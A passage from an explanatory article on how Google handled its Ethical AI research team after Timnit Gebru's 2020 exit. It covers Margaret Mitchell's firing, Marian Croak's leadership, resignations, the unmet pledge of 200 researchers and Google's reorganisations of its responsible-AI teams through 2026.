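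The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. Emails about discrimination at work could easily contain private information about colleagues, and sending them to a personal account could break a security policy whatever the reason. But Google did not say what the "business-sensitive documents" were, so outsiders cannot tell whether she took commercial secrets or only material that would have embarrassed the company.

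Mitchell's supporters suspected retaliation. She had openly blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's exit, and shortly before the company began investigating her, she had told it in an email that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, notes that Mitchell belonged to the new Alphabet Workers Union, which had said in January that it was "concerned" Google was punishing her for her activism. Google replied that its security software had suspended her account automatically. That may explain how the investigation began, but people at Google decided to fire her.

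Google Walkout, a group of employee activists, also objected to how the company had investigated her. The group alleged that investigators had intimidated the remaining members of the team and forced some into interrogations outside working hours, according to The New Republic.

On 19 February, Google concluded two investigations but disclosed much more about one than the other. It told the press which rules Mitchell had broken and how, but its only disclosure about the conduct of the managers who handled Gebru's exit was Dean's regret that they had not shown more sensitivity. Both cases were personnel matters, which a company may have good reasons to keep confidential, so confidentiality alone does not explain the difference. Google also did not say whether its human resources specialists had reviewed Mitchell's departure under the policy for sensitive exits it announced that day.

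## Why Ethical AI researchers felt sidelined, and what became of the organisation

Margaret Mitchell learned from a Bloomberg story that her team had a new head. She was on leave at the time and had no access to Google's systems. The story appeared late on Wednesday 17 February 2021, the night before Google told its staff. "And this is how I find out," she wrote in a tweet reproduced in Android Central's *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams*. She said she had been "completely erased" and her "team taken".

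Several of her colleagues told VentureBeat they found out the same way. One called the team "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021).

### What the researchers objected to

The leak was partly to blame for how the team heard the news, but it came less than a day before the announcement, so the researchers would have had little warning without it. They also believed Croak had promised them a part in the planning. Ghaffary reported on the technology site Recode in June 2021 that Croak had started talking informally with team members some weeks before her appointment. An anonymous researcher recalled that she asked the team to help draft a charter and told them "you should have a say in how you're managed". Croak then "disappeared for a month or two", the researcher said, and came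 back with the new organisation already designed.

The team had itself asked for structural changes. Alex Hanna, who helped draft its demands, complained that "the team that started this process" had been the last to hear the outcome.

Hanna also objected that nobody had been held accountable for Gebru's exit. According to Axios, she tweeted on the day of the announcement that research leaders had "talked a big game about accountability" but that there had been none for anything in the previous three months. Megan Kacholia had just lost oversight of the team, but Google never called that a consequence of Gebru's exit, and Jeff Dean kept his position.

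Gebru told VentureBeat that she had admired Croak and "even confided in" her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done to Gebru and her team. On Twitter she accused Google of presenting a new organisation led by a Black woman "as if we're all interchangeable". In another tweet, quoted by The Next Web, she said the company was "trying to neutralize one Black woman with another". She mainly criticised Google's motives for choosing Croak, whom she called a "highly accomplished trailblazing scientist".

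Journalists also questioned Croak's experience. Axios noted that none of her work related directly to ethical AI. Her doctorate on bias between groups was some preparation, and she had the management experience needed to run a group of about a hundred people. But the Ethical AI team had lost both of its specialist leads and was now under an executive who had never done its kind of research.

Croak also said she wanted people in the field to talk "in a more diplomatic way", which the team could easily hear as a rebuke. Kacholia had cited Gebru's angry message to a mailing list as a reason for ending her employment immediately, and Google's announcement of the new organisation mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. VentureBeat said Croak was calling for a more conciliatory tone about the ways AI can harm people. In context, though, she was talking about the whole field, and she did not accuse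 anyone on the team of being undiplomatic.

### How Croak and Google replied

Croak told the team there had been a miscommunication about the announcement, according to Ghaffary. That might explain the timing, but not why the researchers had no part in drafting the charter.

At the staff meeting on 19 February, the day Google fired Mitchell, Croak said it would take time to deal with the ethics researchers' concerns and repair Google's brand. She asked staff to hold her "fully responsible" for putting things right, according to the recording described by BusinessLIVE. That left open Hanna's question of who would answer for what had already happened.

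Several researchers told Ghaffary that Croak took an apologetic tone in later meetings. She acknowledged the team's pain and Google's lack of progress on the racial and gender diversity of its staff. She kept asking for feedback and assured them that leaders up to Sundar Pichai saw the need for their work. Some members thought she meant well but doubted she had the power to change the conditions that had led to Gebru's exit. Others felt she had made "a series of empty promises", in Ghaffary's words.

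Some other researchers in the field were "more sanguine" about their prospects at Google, Bloomberg reported in April. They declined to be quoted, so their reasons are unknown, but most of the teams that Croak took over had not recently lost their managers. An employee in the wider research division, who disapproved of how Google had treated Gebru, told Ghaffary that it would be irresponsible for everyone who cared about ethics to leave.

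### A team without leads

The best evidence that Google had sidelined the team comes from the months after the reorganisation. In April, according to Bloomberg, managers were telling the researchers that they would replace Gebru and Mitchell "at some point". By June they had not done so. Several sources told Ghaffary that Croak was too senior to be involved in the team's daily work, which left a leadership gap in a team that had once had two leads and a research director.

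The team, by then ten people, managed itself. Members took turns running the weekly staff meeting, and two of them took over telling other teams at Google about the group's research, which had been a large part of Mitchell's role. The team met daily in a private messaging group and asked its former bosses for advice on research. Newer members sometimes did not know whom to ask about basic matters such as where to find their salary or how to get into Google's internal research tools.

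This mattered for the team's influence as well as its morale, because a group with no authority over products depends on people who know which engineers to call. Mitchell told Ghaffary that since she and Gebru had left, "the people threading that needle are gone".

That May, critics attacked Google over a new dermatology app because its test data included far too few people with darker skin. Ghaffary suggested that the Ethical AI team might have helped avoid the problem if Google had consulted it and the team had been functioning better. That is speculation, and Croak's unit did report catching a similar fault in the heart-rhythm software.

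Gebru's exit had interrupted a study of how well Waymo's data worked for pedestrians of different skin tones, but Waymo told Bloomberg that the study had since gone ahead. Waymo would review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them.

None of this proves that Google meant to weaken the team. Google would have struggled to fill the posts even if it had tried hard, because its reputation among likely candidates had collapsed. Tech Brew reported in May 2021 that candidates had turned down interviews and that a leading AI ethics conference had suspended Google's sponsorship. Three groups working for better representation in AI, including Gebru's Black in AI, stopped accepting sponsorship from the company. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, turned down a $60,000 research grant from Google in protest. Dean had told staff in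 February that Google would win back trust by continuing to publish "cutting-edge work". In May he called the controversy a "reputational hit" and said it was time to move on.

The vacancies affected the team in much the same way whatever their cause. Google could have appointed an acting lead from among the researchers, who were already doing the work.

### Resignations

Samy Bengio's resignation in April is weaker evidence. He had said he was "stunned" by Gebru's exit, and he may have left because the reorganisation took the team away from him, but he did not say so. Grant and colleagues reported that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, and he left to lead a new AI research team at Apple.

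Ghaffary found that by June at least four Google employees, including an engineering director and an AI research scientist, had cited Gebru's exit as a reason for leaving. Dean's approval rating on diversity and inclusion had also fallen sharply. He oversaw more than 3,000 people, so the fall suggests that dissatisfaction had spread well beyond the Ethical AI team, but it is little evidence of how Croak was treating that team.

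Hanna had told Ghaffary that she saw little future for serious ethics work at Google unless conditions changed. Hanna left on 2 February 2022, and her teammate Dylan Baker left at the end of that month. Both joined the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after her exit.

*An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) reprints their resignation letters in full. Hanna wrote that she was tired, and described meetings at which senior managers "yelled defensively" when she and her colleagues pointed out harm that products were doing to a marginalised group. She also wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. Most of her letter is a sociological argument that Google, like other technology companies, favours white employees because managers unevenly apply rules that look neutral, such as those for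 hiring and performance reviews.

Baker, who had joined Google in 2017 on a fixed-term programme for new graduates, described a more gradual loss of faith in the company. Leaders spoke earnestly about diversity, but the hiring figures "looked the same to me year after year". Baker came to think that Google no longer saw a reason to let employees influence its direction when they got in the way of growth.

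Neither letter mentions Croak or the reorganisation. Both writers praise the Ethical AI team warmly, and Baker had never felt "so valued, trusted, and encouraged" anywhere else. They blamed the company as a whole and had objected to it for years, so their departures don't show that the new structure drove them out. Still, two of the team's most outspoken members chose to leave after a year under Croak.

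### The promise of 200 researchers

Google's most concrete answer to the doubts about its commitment was a promise to double Croak's responsible-AI team to 200 researchers. Croak announced the plan at a Wall Street Journal event on 11 May 2021, and Kanebridge News reported that the expansion would happen "in the coming years". Croak also said Pichai had agreed to raise the operating budget of a team that evaluates code and products to prevent discrimination.

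Croak gave no deadline or funding figure. When Tech Brew asked, a Google representative said the company had no more details to share on funding. At the event, Croak made a business case for the work, saying that it "severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way".

One member of the Ethical AI team said she had not known about the plan. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the 2018 employee walkout at Google and co-founded the AI Now Institute, said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". She expected the company to hire people who would accept the title of AI ethics researcher without asking questions that might hurt profits. Baker, who still worked at Google then, called extra posts "nothing but posturing" while executives kept blocking or firing people they found threatening.

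The baseline was also unclear. A month before Croak's announcement, a Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI" and that they had produced more than 200 publications in the past year. Croak's target of 200 researchers covered only her own unit, so both statements could be true. But responsible AI at Google had no fixed boundary, and outsiders could not check whether a team had doubled without knowing whom Google was counting.

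Tech Brew followed up on the promise in June 2022. Google would not give a timeline or figures for how headcount or funding had changed over the year. Croak said in a statement that her teams were still growing and that Google was spending more on the field overall. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" and thought the plan had been more "marketing-oriented than actual reality".

Hanna had left four months earlier and worked on one small team within the unit. Google had also said "coming years", so it had not broken the promise by June 2022. Still, the company knew its own headcount, and even partial progress would have been good publicity, so its refusal to give a number makes Hanna's account more credible, at least for the first year.

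Baker told Tech Brew that the number was beside the point, because the balance of power would stay the same however much money Google gave the team: "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could." A larger team could have done more research and built more tools, but it would still have worked for executives who could stop a paper or dismiss its authors.

### The organisation after 2022

Croak's unit outlasted the management structure above it. In April 2023 Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London AI company it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind. Dean, who had run the research division and been Croak's superior in 2021, moved out of management and became Google's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2023).

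A year later, in April 2024, Pichai told employees in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, that he was moving the "Responsible AI teams in Research" to Google DeepMind, along with Google's remaining model-building teams. He wrote that the purpose was to bring the responsible-AI staff "closer to where the models are built and scaled". There was a good case for the change, because the researchers in Croak's unit had worked apart from products and had to persuade other divisions to listen.

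Pichai did not name Croak or list the teams. His description almost certainly covers at least part of her organisation, which was the main responsible-AI group in Google Research, but it may also cover fairness researchers who had never worked for her.

By 2026, Croak was Google's vice president of "Human Centered AI and Foundational ML" (machine learning), according to *Marian Rogers Croak*, a profile by NCWIT, an American organisation for women in computing. She had previously been vice president of Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Pichai's memo had listed foundational machine learning as one of the three areas that Google Research would keep. The most likely explanation for her new title is that Google split her organisation in 2024, sending the responsible-AI teams to DeepMind while she stayed in Google Research with a different remit. However, the profile does not give her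 division, and neither it nor the memo describes such a split.

### Two other responsibility teams

A few months before Pichai's memo, Google broke up another ethics group, Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the AI Principles. The team belonged to the compliance office in Google's global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, and was never part of Croak's organisation. Gennai left in early 2024, and Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, another group in global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Pichai was probably referring to this transfer when he wrote that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team.

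In August 2026 Google announced another move, transferring DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported it after seeing the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the change to early September. It was part of a broader reorganisation in which Hassabis also gave up his "day-to-day operational responsibilities", as ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reported.

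The team tested AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Its members feared that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of the developers' work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, which would make it harder to know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

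Google replied that many of its teams worked on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Members of the 2026 team feared losing their closeness to the model builders, which Pichai had given in 2024 as the reason for moving responsible-AI staff into DeepMind.

Some of them may once have worked for Croak, since responsible-AI researchers from her division had joined DeepMind two years earlier. But Blueprint for Free Speech's account mentions neither her nor the 2024 transfer, and the risk testing it describes was not part of the work Google gave her in 2021. There is no good evidence that the 90-person team grew out of her organisation.
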